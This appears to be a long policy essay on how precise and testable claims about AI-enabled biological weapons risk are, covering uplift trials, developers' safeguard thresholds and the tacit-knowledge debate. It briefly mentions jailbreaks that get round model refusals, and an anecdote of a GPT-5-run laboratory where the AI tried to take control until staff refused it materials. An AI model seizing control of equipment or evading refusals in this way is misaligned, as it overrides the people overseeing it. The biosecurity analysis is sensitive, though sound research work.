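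The SecureBio employee liked the proposal but doubted that secret evidence is unusual in security matters, since laws about spying and nuclear secrets often draw on what intelligence agencies know. Another commenter replied that rulers can invent secret evidence when they want it, as with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The comparison with intelligence agencies also assumes some form of oversight. Legislators with security clearance can question an agency about its files but have no routine access to a non-profit's.

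The employee's other answer is more persuasive. The policy under discussion would have made developers liable if someone misused a model whose weights they had released. Only one step in the argument for it, the claim that LLMs would soon give dangerous help, relied on information too hazardous to publish. The other steps could be debated openly, including whether users can strip the safeguards from open models and whether liability would make developers more careful. The employee thought researchers could make progress reasonably safely even on the claim about dangerous help, by running more thorough tests than the Llama 2 exercise. If so, the need for secrecy justifies much less of the missing evidence than its defenders sometimes suggest.

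### Which missing details are dangerous

A speaker can withhold one part of a warning and publish the rest. The table divides a warning into seven fields, with invented examples. It treats the hardest missing piece as the most hazardous, following Lewis and colleagues, and draws on Bakerlee and Alexanian's list of safe topics.

| Field | Usually safe to publish | Where the hazard begins |
|---|---|---|
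| Actor | "A biology graduate working alone" | A profile that reveals which skill or facility has become unnecessary |
| Agent class | "A contagious pathogen" | A specific agent whose potential few people have noticed |
| Casualty scale | "At least 10,000 deaths" | An explanation of what would make the agent so deadly |
| Date | "By the end of 2030" | Timing that points to a particular technical advance |
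| Probability | "2% a year" | Separate figures that rank the possible approaches |
| Limiting step | A generic stage, such as production | The exact obstacle and what would remove it |
| Method | The fact that a well-known method exists | Working instructions |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the method, followed by the limiting step. A report could state that a lone graduate has a 2% chance per year of killing at least 10,000 people with a contagious pathogen before 2031, and readers would learn nothing about how to do it. That estimate might attract attention, but no more than a claim that such weapons are easy to make. It is also specific enough for other people to dispute the number.

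The exceptions usually involve comparing a claim with an earlier one. Suppose an institute says for years that only states could carry out a certain kind of attack, then says that graduate students could too. An attentive reader can infer that an obstacle is gone and start looking for whatever removed it. A probability estimate can reveal as much if it jumps from 1% to 5% in the month a particular design tool comes out. The institute could avoid this by publishing one figure a year for all agent classes together. Forecasters could still score that figure, but it would reveal less about where the institute thinks the danger lies.

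The casualty field can also contain an idea hazard. In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mouse virus had killed vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone would apply the same idea to a related human disease. Much of the dangerous information was the outcome, that vaccination could fail, so removing the methods would not have made the paper harmless. Some scientists replied that the result was predictable, and others that it prompted useful work on drugs. Before 2001, a casualty estimate that assumed such a failure could have revealed the idea. It would reveal much less today, and Bakerlee and Alexanian's imaginary virus may resist every current vaccine.

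Even in these cases, the speaker can usually make a detail less specific instead of omitting it. "A contagious pathogen" can replace the name of an agent, and "within ten years" can replace a date that would identify a technology. The broader claim is harder to refute, but it still rules something out.

Some of the remaining vagueness has causes other than information hazards. Mauroni wants to know which states would use AI to develop a novel weapon. One of 80,000 Hours' experts says that governments avoid such accusations mainly because they want to keep working with the countries concerned. Gregory Lewis, replying to Crawford and colleagues, wrote that the main reason for discretion in biosecurity is often, "perhaps usually", something other than information hazards. He cited political sensitivities and the risk that inexperienced advocates would alienate powerful institutions. These may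 be good reasons for silence, but they don't imply that the missing detail would help an attacker.

Caution explains why Amodei does not describe methods, but it is a poor explanation for why he omits the starting rate behind his "doubling or tripling" figure. A high rate might encourage attackers, but hardly more than the phrase "an easy way to kill millions of people" already does. Caution also cannot explain why he gives no deadline for "sooner or later". He may not know either number, or he may think a warning does not need them.

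## The case that a warning need not be a prediction

A warning can be a good reason to act without being a forecast of an attack. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defends the company's safeguards this way. OpenAI concedes that its assessments "can't definitively predict real-world misuse", but refuses to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection is enough.

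The reasoning resembles a decision to buy insurance. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe without a safeguard, *H* the cost of the catastrophe, *r* the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and *C* the safeguard's yearly cost. The safeguard is worth buying when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*rH*).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose an attack would cost $10 trillion, and a filter costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. The filter is then worth its price if the yearly probability of an attack is above one in 50,000. Someone who is 99.9% sure that no attack will happen next year could still have good reason to pay for it. But the calculation still depends on the probability of an attack, so a speaker who declines to forecast one still needs some idea of how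 likely it is.

Tests of AI models are often too crude to show which side of such a line *p* falls on, so someone has to decide what happens in cases of doubt. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards if a model reached a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it.

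### Three launches in 2025

The rule first made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Under this standard, filters scan prompts and answers for dangerous biological content, and more than 100 controls protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" in its announcement (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

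A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. Users would notice no difference. But if a later study found Opus 4 harmless, Anthropic would have to retract a claim that the model had reached ASL-3, though not a claim that it was treating the model as if it had, because it had been unsure in May.

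OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out long tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in biology, meaning able to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent had reached the "High" level, and the test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions that required exhaustive literature searches, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students with lab experience, but it also made errors that could set a semi-experienced person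 back by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several minor improvements could together push a model over the threshold. This is a sound warning against comparing each model only with the one before, since a company that does so may never see a jump big enough to worry it. But the argument does not show which improvement crosses the threshold, and it would have supported the same decision one model earlier or later.

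OpenAI's reason changed again in August, when it treated GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates and said the model was still on the cusp of the High threshold. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5 performed roughly as well as o3, which OpenAI had kept below High. Anyone who read the label as a measurement would have concluded that GPT-5 was more dangerous than o3, but SecureBio's results gave little support for that.

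NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI, found no strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but still judged Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 "largely justified". The two findings are compatible because a low score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score has several possible explanations.

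### What would have ruled it out

One objection is that "we cannot rule it out" applies to almost anything, because no trial can show that a risk is zero. If ten novices attempt a task and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 straight failures the upper limit is still about 1%, which would be alarming for an attack that could kill millions. To rule something out, a tester therefore has to choose a level of risk in advance and show that the model falls below it.

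Anthropic used rule-out tests, meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which are harder to pass and meant to show that it is above. In the most elaborate test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The table compares results for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside it, with the cutoffs Anthropic had set.

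| Test | Reassuring result | Worrying result | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet group | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% | Above 80% | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| Weapons questions answered at expert level | Fewer than 27 of 33 | 27 or more | 17 | 17 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Below the expert average of 22.1% | 22.1% or more | Above | Above |

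Anthropic did not apply "cannot rule out" to every model and every safety level. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 and released that model under the older, lighter standard. It also ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level up, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

The published thresholds did not settle either case, however. Opus 4's 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company thought it was too close to the limit. Sonnet 4's virology scores were in a middle range that called for further evaluation, and Anthropic cleared it anyway. Both judgements are defensible. The Opus 4 group would have reached 2.8 if it had averaged 70% instead of 63%, a small difference in a trial of this size, and Opus 4 had exceeded the threshold for concern on one virology task. But Anthropic had published neither a safety margin nor a rule for combining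 the tests, so outsiders cannot say exactly which results would have cleared Opus 4.

The planning trial had another flaw. Ho and Berg point out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, so no model could have produced a worrying score if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points. By those measures, the trial could indicate that a model was not dangerous or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model was dangerous.

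### When success looks like a false alarm

Once a company has safeguards in place, it can no longer observe what would have happened without them. Anthropic's 2026 report considers an attacker who uses a widely known jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals. The company believes this "would be a very significant threat model in the absence of the safeguards", and rates the remaining risk as "very low but not negligible". If safeguards cut a yearly risk of 2% by 95%, a risk of 0.1% remains. A sceptic might say that the risk was 0.1% all along and the safeguards do nothing. On either view, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 99.9%, so no number of such years can settle the argument.

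The same difficulty arose with the millennium bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, and many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Businesses and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and 1 January 2000 brought few serious failures. Defenders of the spending said the repairs had worked. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had prepared less but fared almost as well. The defenders answered that those countries relied less on old software and had benefited from repairs that suppliers made elsewhere.

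Engineers in that dispute could set the clock forward on a test machine and watch a program fail, which proved the fault was real but left the total damage uncertain. AI developers can also test parts of their claim. They can run trials with an unprotected model to measure how much it would help an attacker, and attack their own safeguards to see how well they hold. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a jailbreak that works across a whole set of forbidden biological questions. In February 2026 it said it knew of no such jailbreak in public circulation since May 2025, although it had been slower than it hoped to fix the ones it found privately. Some safeguards are harder to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of OpenAI's July launch, calls a claim to have met the company's security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". No test of a model or a filter can show that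 somebody would have attacked if the safeguards had not been there.

Models without comparable safeguards offer a partial comparison, as Italy and South Korea did. Outside developers can strip the safeguards from an open model, as they did with Llama 2. If capable models without safeguards lead to attacks, the first attempts and arrests should involve people who used them. A long period without such cases would be some evidence against the claim that Claude's filters are holding back a serious threat.

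The comparison is fair only if the open model is about as capable as the protected one, and few developers had published enough to show this. Ho and Berg found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released no information about biological risk tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial at only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Companies cannot see what people do with a model they run on their own computers, and an attacker might work for months or years before leaving any visible sign. A good open substitute would also weaken the case for the filters, since an attacker whom Claude refused could switch to it.

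### Precaution without an end date or a number

A provisional measure can become permanent if nobody says what would end it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it "may remove or adjust" the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, but it set no deadline and did not say which test would settle the question. In February 2026 it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. By then it required ASL-3 for every model with general abilities similar to or greater than Opus 4's, and reserved the planning trial for weaker models. Its report on Opus 4.6 reprints the result for Opus 4. Skipping the trial for stronger models saves money, but those models stay under ASL-3 because of a doubt about Opus 4 that Anthropic never resolved, and they get no new planning trial that could show they don't need the protections.

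Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Slower studies have not resolved the matter. A large wet-lab trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary, Anthropic later judged that a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. This supports another reason Anthropic gave in 2025, which was to develop and refine the protections before it needed them, though it does not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold at that time.

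The precautionary defence can also hide how likely the speaker thinks the harm is. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) places the subject "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and adds that staff disagree about the size of the risk. The company's documentation for Opus 4 says that its best estimates of real-world uplift come from a probabilistic model, but gives no figure from that model. "Very low but not negligible" could mean one in a thousand a year or one in a million. On the invented costs above, only the higher probability would justify the filter.

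The missing probability matters more as the proposed measure becomes more expensive. Filters on one company's model are fairly cheap, so a small probability of catastrophe can justify them. Suppose a law restricting all developers cost $100 billion a year and halved the risk of a $10 trillion attack. The probability of attack needed to justify the measure would rise from one in 50,000 a year to one in 50. Anthropic acted on its own uncertainty when it protected Opus 4, but concedes that the same uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

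## Vagueness in claims that the barriers will hold

Many people who doubt that AI warrants industry-wide restrictions rely on a forecast that the practical barriers to biological weapons will hold. Like a warning, this forecast can be checked only if it specifies an actor, a measure and a date.

### The practitioners' case

In 2026 Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for the Golden Gate Institute for AI. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports that they think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a contagious disease, and a state that vaccinates its own people first reveals its plan. For almost any real-world goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. In September 2026 the biologist François Belloux similarly told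 the Argentine outlet El Destape that there are much better ways to kill people, with or without AI.

The weapons are also hard to make. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that finding instructions is the easy part, because scientists have published most of the relevant techniques. Carrying them out takes judgement that people acquire by failing repeatedly beside someone experienced. A student can need more than 50 attempts just to move a small amount of liquid accurately. Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and microbiologists, but it harmed nobody when it sprayed what it believed was a deadly bacterium from a rooftop, because it had made mistakes at several stages.

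State programmes had similar trouble. The Soviet institute that had designed two weapons sent factories long protocols and samples, but the factories could not use these effectively without the designers' practical knowledge. The Hear This Idea episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes its guest, a scholar at George Mason University, as one of the key voices on how such problems have held back both states and terrorists.

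Some specialists therefore expect chatbots to make little difference. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told El Destape that AI speeds up the search for information, but that the real obstacles are materials, equipment and technical knowledge. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, said that current chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to the Greek outlet enikos.gr, which summarised a *New York Times* analysis. He added that models built specifically for biology could change this.

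The practitioners can be specific when asked for numbers. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the means to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including those in industry. He arrived at 40 to 70 by assuming that 10% have the knowledge for one difficult stage, that one laboratory in ten has the equipment, and that one person in 100 has unsupervised access for long enough.

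The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, which the experts can trace to their disagreement about how hard that stage is and whether colleagues would notice the work. Outsiders can also question the arithmetic. Montague treats his three conditions as independent when he multiplies, but people who know how to do the work probably tend to be in laboratories equipped for it. If all of them were in such laboratories, his answer would rise to between 400 and 700.

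### What the usual phrases leave open

The phrases that circulate in public debate are much less specific than these estimates.

| Claim | Actor | Barrier | What would refute it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge is "the binding constraint" (Olvera) | Someone without a mentor or years of practice | Laboratory skill | AI or robots taking over the skill; no amount given | "At least for now" |
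| Information is not the real barrier (Bellamy) | None | Materials, equipment, technical knowledge | Not stated | None |
| Chatbots have not yet radically changed the risk (Endy) | None | None | Better biology models might; no amount given | None |
| AI "doesn't yet significantly change the calculus" (Olvera) | "Someone wanting to cause harm" | Poor appeal compared with other weapons | New motives, new kinds of attacker or automation; no amount given | None |

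The claim "Information is not the barrier" is ambiguous. It may mean that information is not the only barrier, which hardly anyone disputes. It may also mean that better information would make no difference, which would be surprising, since an attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Bellamy's own list of obstacles includes technical knowledge, and some of that is information. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina lists among the big unanswered questions how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

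Sceptics also switch from one barrier to another and from one actor to another. Jason Kelly of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks told El Destape about a laboratory directed by OpenAI's GPT-5, where the AI failed to take control because the staff refused to give it the substances it requested. Their refusal is reassuring about that laboratory's staff, but it has no bearing on how much skill a human attacker needs. Olivia Scharfman of the Institute for Progress points out in the same article that an AI could pay someone to do the work.

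The "calculus" in Olvera's phrase is an attacker's choice of weapon. She argues that AI also helps people plan bombings and cyberattacks, so biological weapons gain no special appeal. But the danger can grow even if attackers' choices stay the same. Suppose 1,000 people are planning attacks, 1% of them choose a biological weapon, and 1% of those succeed. The expected number of successful biological attacks is 0.1. If AI doubles the success rate for every kind of weapon, the same ten people still choose biological weapons, but the expected number rises to 0.2. The argument also applies less to the rare attacker who wants an uncontrollable epidemic.

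Later events cannot refute "not yet", just as they cannot refute "sooner or later", because "not yet" is a claim only about the present. Researchers can test it on current models, but the result soon goes out of date. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found no immediate risk in December 2024. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that by April 2025 OpenAI was describing its models as approaching high risk. Both statements could have been correct when they were made.

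Lentzos and colleagues made a more testable claim in 2024. They said the use of biological weapons was unlikely to increase "in the next few years", which specifies an outcome and a rough period. But they limited the claim to AI "in its current configurations", so an attack involving a later model would not clearly count against it.

### The challenge to tacit knowledge

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reject the premise behind much of this reassurance. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), they argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create "a false sense of security".

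One case is that of Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, explains that he had no real scientific training, learned from online sources and solved unexpected problems as they arose. Brent and McKelvey claim that his chemistry was easily more complex than routine laboratory work with animal viruses.

The two kinds of work differ in more than complexity. Lentzos and colleagues stress that living organisms evolve and react to handling, so working with them takes long periods of trial and error. Olvera adds that a trace of contamination that a chemist could ignore can multiply and ruin a culture. One success is also weak evidence about the odds, since nobody knows how many similar people tried and gave up. And Breivik managed without an LLM, which suggests that a determined person can pick up practical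 skill alone. That would make the barrier lower than sceptics think, but it would also leave less for AI to add.

The other piece of evidence is a set of dialogues with three models from 2024. Brent and McKelvey judged that the models gave accurate guidance for a demanding stage of work with viruses, and concluded that such models can already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. Sceptics doubt that users could follow that guidance. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, mentions the paper and then includes a caution from the microbiologist Michael Imperiale that the work is not so simple in practice. Active Site's finding that an LLM gave novices no significant help in the lab supports his caution, though it doesn't show what an unusually persistent user could do.

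People with laboratory experience also disagree about how high the barrier is. A reader who has worked with DNA replied to Olvera that she was exaggerating, that most tasks require only basic coordination and first-year university chemistry, and that Aum Shinrikyo was freakishly incompetent. Brent and McKelvey are right that many assessments have assumed the tacit-knowledge barrier without measuring it, but their dialogues do not measure it either.

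### How "tacit" can become unfalsifiable

Part of the problem is how "tacit" is defined. Brent and McKelvey use it for knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, and *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* concludes that such knowledge is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. Since a chatbot's answers are mostly words, the claim that "a chatbot cannot supply tacit knowledge" is nearly true by this definition, and it is not evidence of what an attacker could or could not do.

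No result can then refute the claim. Models have outscored most experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but a sceptic can answer that the skills in it were evidently never tacit. If a future model coaches beginners through a camera and their technique improves, the sceptic can say that technique was never tacit either. Each answer keeps the claim true by narrowing what it covers. The Belfer Center writes that LLMs can substitute for "previously tacit knowledge", which implies that the knowledge is no longer tacit.

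Jasper Götting of SecureBio gave Transformer a possible explanation for the test results. People may call a skill tacit because they can't keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience connecting them, whereas an LLM can. If he is right, some "tacit" knowledge is ordinary information, but too much of it for people to remember without that experience.

Those who warn about AI can also use "tacit knowledge" too broadly, to support the opposite conclusion. 80,000 Hours titled part of an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". The interviewer, Wiblin, groups together understanding experiments, working out what went wrong, and "literally the motions that you're doing with your hands". The virology test presents pictures and descriptions of failed experiments, so a high score is evidence of the ability to work out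 what went wrong, but not of manual skill.

Both sides could avoid the problem by listing the skills before the test and naming each one by its task, such as measuring small volumes, keeping a culture clean or recognising which step failed. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that divide the work into such elements. Olvera also warns that tests of textbook knowledge will not detect it if AI starts to acquire practical skill. At a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, experts named tacit knowledge as one of the things that make rigorous measurement difficult. A list of tasks would remove some of that difficulty.

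### Two claims that could fail

"Tacit knowledge is the bottleneck" could become the following claim, with numbers chosen for illustration:

*In any randomised trial that reports by the end of 2028, gives at least 200 people without biology training the best public LLM for eight weeks, and sets them a fixed series of harmless laboratory tasks, no more than 15% of that group would be expected to finish.*

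The 15% ceiling is more than twice the 5–7% in Active Site's trial. A single result could still exceed it by chance, so the sceptic should also state a margin. In a trial of 200 people, the claim might count as refuted if 40 or more finish. That would happen only about 3% of the time if the true rate were exactly 15%, but almost certainly if it were 30%. The sceptic would also have to agree beforehand that the tasks require the skills in question, or they could blame a failed prediction on an easy trial.

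If the claim failed, a control group would show whether the LLM had lowered the barrier or the barrier had been low all along.

The second rewrite replaces a "not yet" about automation. Olvera reports that automated laboratories need expert recalibration for each new procedure, and that even the most sceptical people she interviewed expect general-purpose robots to make expertise easier to transfer eventually. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 designing and running 36,000 experiments with Ginkgo, but adds that most cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, can automate only specific workflows. A testable version would be:

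*Until the end of 2029, if people without biology training use an AI model to direct a commercial automated laboratory through ten harmless procedures that are new to it, without help from its experts, they will complete no more than two.*

Three completed procedures would refute the claim. If nobody runs the test, the claim remains open, and the sceptic cannot count the lack of a result as evidence for it.

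Sceptics who find these limits too strict can choose their own, which would show how strong a barrier they expect. Someone who insists that skill is a formidable barrier but will commit only to a ceiling of 90% is forecasting a weak one.

### Who owes the detail?

There is a case for holding those who warn to a higher standard, because they usually want somebody to pay for a safeguard or accept a restriction, and people who ask for a sacrifice ordinarily have to justify it. Unqualified sceptical claims are also easier to refute. One success would disprove "no novice will manage this with an LLM", whereas no single failure would disprove "a novice could". Sceptics lose this advantage when they add "yet" or "significantly".

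The case for asking more of sceptics rests on the harm that could follow if they are wrong, since the event that would most clearly refute them is a successful attack. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants layered defences in place before AI-enabled weapons become "demonstrably effective". On this view, sceptics have to name an earlier, harmless observation that would change their minds, because waiting for an attack is too dangerous.

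A cruder version puts the whole burden of proof on sceptics. Noahpinion's *Here’s how we’re all going to die* describes a teenager who destroys civilisation with an AI-designed virus, and says the writer has yet to hear "an even halfway-convincing argument" that this is far-fetched. That is weak evidence that the scenario is realistic, particularly if he has mostly heard slogans. The post puts the odds of civilisation collapsing through AI-enabled bioterrorism at about 10%, which is more than most people on either side offer. But the writer says the figure is off the top of his head, and it has no deadline.

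Describing obstacles can be as hazardous as describing methods, so neither side can claim a special exemption for secrecy. Olvera says that the people who understand the risks best mostly do not write about them in public, and that advocacy groups have incentives to dwell on worst cases. But readers cannot check unpublished expertise, whether it is reassuring or alarming, and a group's incentives do not determine whether its claims are true.

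GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that numbers would help both sides find the premises on which they differ. How precise a sceptic needs to be depends on the measure under discussion. Saying only that the evidence for a law is weak makes no forecast, but saying that a safeguard is not worth its cost implies one. On the invented costs used earlier, someone who rejects the filter must put the yearly probability of an attack below one in 50,000, while someone who rejects the law need only put it below one in 50. The laboratory skill required and the weapons' poor appeal may be good enough reasons to reject the law, but rejecting the filter takes far stronger evidence.

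## What developers' thresholds and the law mean by their key words

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds that determine which models need strong safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, describes an emerging consensus on the main biological threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls the companies' agreement "only textual", because they have not agreed on how to measure what the words describe.

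The table lists five current thresholds. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised on 8 July. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues still quoted both as current in July 2026.

| Threshold | Actor | Kind of threat | Scale of harm | Baseline | Test named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None | None |
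| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Novel weapons, from design to release | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 | None |
| OpenAI High | "Novices" | Known threats | None in the definition; "severe harm" elsewhere in the policy | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or a model working without people | A highly dangerous novel threat, or a full production cycle run by the model | As for High | None | None |
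| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | "Severe scale" | None in the definition | "Reference scenarios", not described |

### Who counts as a novice

In everyday speech, a novice is someone with no training, like the participants in the MIT classroom exercise. OpenAI uses the word for anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of such a background. Amazon's threshold concerns a "non-subject matter expert", which could include a physicist with a doctorate. Microsoft has separate thresholds for low-skilled people and medium-skilled people, such as those with a technical education. A chemistry graduate may therefore be a novice to OpenAI and medium-skilled to Microsoft.

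These differences limit what a trial can show. Even if untrained volunteers gain nothing from a model, science graduates might gain a lot because they can act on its answers. If the volunteers do gain, graduates might gain less because they already know some of what its answers contain. Only a trial with graduates would settle whether the model helps the people OpenAI has in mind.

Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources instead of their skill. Anterola and colleagues infer that these actors have about the same expertise as those the other companies describe, but a well-funded group can lack skill, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures showed.

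The time an attacker has also matters. The definition Anthropic used in 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, described attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The current definition of CB-1 mentions neither time nor money, so it doesn't distinguish an attacker with a few days and no funding from one with a year and a budget.

### How much help is significant

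Companies set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, but none gives a number for how much help that is. The Forum concedes that "significant" is ambiguous, that developers have to rely on their own judgement, and that this makes it harder to compare companies.

Even a numerical threshold would need to specify whether it measures the relative or absolute increase in the chance of success. A rise from one in 10,000 to five in 10,000 is fivefold, while a rise from 20% to 30% is only 1.5-fold but adds far more successes for the same number of attempts. "Significant" could describe either rise, depending on which measure the speaker has in mind.

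"Significant" also has a technical meaning in statistics, where it describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce. In a trial the size of Active Site's, a model that doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10% would usually fail to produce a statistically significant result, though a policymaker might well consider the doubling significant. "The trial found no significant uplift" therefore does not mean that the model gives no significant help in the sense used in safety policies.

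Companies' thresholds also differ in what the model has to help with. In 2025 Anthropic's lower threshold covered significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. Since February 2026 it has covered help to "create/obtain and deploy" one. Read literally, the new wording excludes a model that helps people make a weapon but not release it, which the old wording included. OpenAI's High threshold covers only help with creating a threat.

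Google DeepMind's threshold, by contrast, depends on "additional expected harm" and not just on the help a model can give. Anterola and colleagues point out that under the companies' cyber thresholds, one model could reach OpenAI's High without reaching Google DeepMind's level. The same could happen in biology. A model might make novices much better at planning while nearly all still fail in the laboratory. That could count as meaningful assistance, yet expected harm would barely change. In November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold, while OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High. Outsiders cannot tell from those two decisions whether Gemini was less capable or Google DeepMind's threshold was harder to reach.

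### Help compared with what

OpenAI measures assistance against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which included GPT-4. A new model will therefore tend to show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's.

The Forum notes that comparing models against a fixed baseline year can reveal a gradual rise in danger, like the small steps between models that worried OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT agent. If each of five successive models makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it, the attacker's chance of success ends up about 2.5 times as high as it was before the five models (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5).

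Using a fixed year as the baseline also has drawbacks. As time passes, a model can count as dangerous for giving help that anyone could get from a free competing model, and restricting it would prevent little harm. Testers also can't easily limit a control group to the internet as it was in 2021. Amazon avoids both problems by comparing a model with other publicly available research and tools, but then faces the problem of small steps. The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question.

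In its launch post for Claude Fable 5, a model related to Mythos 5, Anthropic describes uplift more strictly, as help towards serious harm that malicious actors "couldn't have received from other sources". Read literally, this means a model gives no uplift if it saves someone six months of searching for information they would eventually have found, although most trials would count that saving.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

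Most companies don't put a number on catastrophic harm, but lawmakers have. SB 53, a California law on advanced AI passed in 2025, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. In one passage they shorten the casualty figure to "more than 50 deaths", which would exclude an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody.

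The companies' figures, where they exist, are much higher than California's 50. OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and its February risk report quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from that pandemic.

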